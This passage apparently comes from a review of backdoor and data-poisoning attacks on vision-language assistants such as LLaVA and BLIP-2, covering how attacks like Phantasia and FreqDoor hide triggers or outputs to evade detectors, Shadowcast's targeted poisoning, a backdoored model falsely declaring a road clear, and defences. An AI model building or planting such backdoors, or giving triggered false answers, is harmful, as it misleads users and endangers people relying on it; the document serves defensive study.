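where $s_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without that word. If a caption has a perplexity of 400 and removing one word lowers it to 250, that word scores 150. ONION-R removes the highest-scoring word and repeats the calculation until the sentence looks normal. Finally, it deletes everything between the first and last words it removed, because planted phrases are usually continuous. This cut TrojVLM's success rate from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%.

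The second, STRIP-P, adapts STRIP by measuring the perplexity of the assistant's answers to five blended versions of the image. If a trigger forces a fixed answer, the perplexity stays low and hardly varies. STRIP-P separated nearly all triggered images from clean ones for two other attacks.

### Answers to a hidden question

Tran and Nguyen then designed an attack, also called Phantasia, to get past both checks. When the trigger is present, the assistant ignores the user's question and answers one that the attacker chose in advance. The answer depends on the picture, so it changes when STRIP-P blends in another image. It is also ordinary language, so ONION-R finds nothing to delete.

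The attacker adds a trigger of faint random noise to images from a public dataset and has LLaVA answer the hidden question about each one. One copy of the victim model, the teacher, is trained to answer that question about triggered images when asked it openly. A second copy, the student, is trained to give the same answer when the user asks something else, and to match the teacher's word probabilities and the parts of the image the teacher attends to. About 1,000 poisoned examples mixed with as many clean ones were enough.

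The tests covered LLaVA, BLIP-2 and the older BLIP. For captioning, the hidden instruction was to write an advertising slogan inspired by the scene, and for question answering it was to name the most prominent colours. An automatic judge found that the models performed the hidden task on every triggered captioning request. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, the planted answers scored 73.1 for similarity to the reference answers with BLIP, 68.5 with BLIP-2 and 43.1 with LLaVA. BLIP's slogans scored only 20.4, but many different slogans can suit one picture.

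The teacher added little in the question-answering test. Ordinary training on the same kind of data scored 72.7 on BLIP, compared with 73.1 for Phantasia. The danger therefore comes mainly from the hidden question, which an attacker can plant without the teacher.

ONION-R removed nothing from Phantasia's answers. STRIP-P detected the attack only when the hidden question required a different form of answer from the user's question, such as two words when the user had asked for a caption.

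These checks don't measure whether a person would be fooled. Someone who asks for a description and gets an advertising slogan will probably notice, as will someone who asks what sport people are playing and is told "blue and white". A second model that checks whether each answer addresses the question might catch such cases too. It would have more trouble if the hidden question were similar to the real one, such as asking for the second-closest object instead of the closest.

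### Triggers in the image's frequencies

FreqDoor, which Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, published in September 2026, hides the trigger instead of the output. Like CTRL, it treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its peaks fall. The attacker picks another image as the source of the trigger and mixes some of its amplitudes into the clean image:

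$$\tilde{A}=(1-M)\odot A_c+M\odot\big[(1-\alpha)A_c+\alpha A_s\big].$$

Here $A_c$ and $A_s$ are the amplitudes of the clean and source images, $M$ is 1 for the selected waves and 0 for the rest, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.15. The phases stay the same, which preserves the outlines of objects.

Prodhan and colleagues trained only the connector, on 60% clean and 40% poisoned pairs, to insert a fixed text into the answer. The table gives success rates. The last two columns show the results on Flickr8k after JPEG compression and after blurring.

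| Assistant | Flickr8k | COCO | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | Flickr8k, JPEG | Flickr8k, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 89.3% | 99.6% | 98.1% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 83.6% | 92.4% | 85.9% | 64.0% | 75.9% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 54.5% | 79.6% | 89.6% | 53.2% | 8.5% |

The attack is strongest on Flickr8k and clearly weaker on LLaVA with COCO photographs. Blurring nearly stops it on LLaVA but not on the other two. When the researchers restricted the trigger to coarse waves, it worked on 50% to 56% of images, compared with at most 4% for medium or fine waves. This may explain why blur, which removes fine detail, often leaves enough of the trigger for the attack to work.

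Calling the trigger "imperceptible" overstates how well it is hidden. At the normal setting, triggered images scored 0.90 for structural similarity to the originals. INACTIVE's faint trigger scored 0.96, though on different images. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.05 at test time raised the similarity to 0.93 but cut the attack's success rate to between 20% and 32%.

The detector results also need care. On BLIP-2, Prodhan and colleagues report that Beatrix caught 57.6% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 5% and had an AUC of 0.99. Both figures can't be right, because a detector with that catch rate has an AUC of at most

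$$0.05\times0.576+0.95\times1\approx0.979.$$

Either way, Beatrix was useful on BLIP-2. On LLaVA it caught only 5.0%, no better than flagging images at random.

FreqDoor still outputs a fixed phrase inside a normal answer, a weakness that ONION-R exploits. Prodhan and colleagues tested filters on images and internal features but not on the text. An assistant that screens its answers may therefore be better protected than these results suggest.

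### Shadowcast needs no trigger

Comparisons of these attacks often include Shadowcast, a form of targeted poisoning. The attacker contributes training images whose captions match what a person sees, but faint noise makes the encoder represent each image as a different subject. The assistant learns to link that subject with the wrong text and then misdescribes ordinary, unaltered photographs of it. For example, the attack can make an assistant present junk food as healthy.

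Liu and Zhang tried to use Shadowcast to make LLaVA describe other pictures as a scene with a cat. When they built the poison from photographs of golden retrievers, LLaVA described 86.0% of new golden retriever photographs this way. When they built it from randomly chosen photographs, the rate on COCO was 3.4%, so the attack needs poison photographs with a consistent subject.

To detect this kind of poisoning, a defender should use ordinary photographs to check the assistant's answers about subjects that someone might want to misrepresent, rather than scan for a trigger. Unlike a backdoor, this poisoning shows up in a clean test if the test includes the targeted subject.

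### When the answer becomes an action

A false description can do more harm when it is used to control a vehicle. Liu and Zhang give an example with a traffic photograph and the larger LLaVA model. When asked whether it could keep its speed, the clean model answered no, citing other vehicles waiting at a red light. With BadVision's trigger, the backdoored model answered yes, described a clear, tree-lined road, and added that an immediate left turn would be safe.

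This was a conversation about one digital image, without a car or a driving simulator. An attacker would also have to get the noise into the camera's picture. BadVLMDriver (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024), an attack on driving assistants, avoids that problem by using a physical object as the trigger. AttackVLA's tests on physical robots went further.

An attack is easier if it only has to make the model fail. A second version of BadVision pushes triggered images away from their normal embeddings without choosing a target. It took two hours to train and also evaded DECREE. LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 77.6% to 0.5% when the trigger was present. Guessing on the yes-or-no questions alone would have scored above 15%, so the model had evidently stopped producing usable answers. A control system could detect that kind of failure and stop the vehicle, but it would get no such warning from a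 fluent, false description of an empty road.

### Small open models

The experiments on BadVision, TrojVLM, VLOOD, Phantasia and FreqDoor all used open models from the BLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA families. The largest language model among them has 13 billion parameters. Even FreqDoor, the newest of the five, used BLIP-2 with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. The success rates from these experiments can't be carried over to the much larger commercial assistants of 2026, whose makers may also train the encoder and screen inputs and outputs.

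The only comparison across model sizes shows no consistent trend. When Liu and Zhang moved from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA to the 13-billion-parameter version, BadVision stayed at 100% and Shadowcast rose from 86% to 88%, but ImgTrojan, which poisons the fine-tuning data with a visible patch, fell from 86.3% to 65.7%. An attack on the encoder may depend less on the size of the language model, since larger versions often use the same encoder.

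### Fine-tuning on other people's examples

VLOOD, Phantasia and FreqDoor used training sets that were 40% to 50% poisoned. A dishonest provider can poison that much data, but a stranger who contributes to a public collection of images and instructions usually can't. The evidence at lower rates is mixed. Three kinds of image trigger failed when 0.1% of LLaVA-7B's fine-tuning data was poisoned, while some of the triggers in *BackdoorVLM* worked at a poisoning rate of about 1%.

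A developer who has the training data can filter it before the final training run, for instance with EVO-Detect if she also has some trusted examples. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) addresses backdoors in multimodal large language models (MLLMs) when the developer has no such outside help.

Filters that look for unusual attention to one part of the image may miss newer attacks. In TrojVLM, the backdoored model focused on the patch in the corner. Tran and Nguyen found that a model backdoored with Phantasia attended to the relevant objects, such as a surfboard when it wrote about surfing. They conclude that a defender looking at attention maps would see nothing unusual, though they did not test EVO-Detect, which doesn't rely on attention alone.

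The failed version of VLOOD suggests another defence. It penalised the model for differing from its clean predecessor on clean images, which eliminated the backdoor even though half of the training examples were poisoned. A developer who starts from a trusted assistant could add the same penalty when fine-tuning on untrusted data. She would need some images she knows to be clean, and the penalty might also stop the assistant from learning what she wants to teach it. Lyu and colleagues measured the penalty's effect on the backdoor only as an obstacle to their attack.

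Someone who downloads a finished assistant can compare its encoder and language model with the published originals. TrojVLM and FreqDoor put the backdoor in the connector, so both of those parts would match. If the encoder and language model are genuine, she can train a new connector on data she trusts, which takes far less computing power than retraining the whole assistant. She then has to test the assembled system and screen its answers as well as the images.
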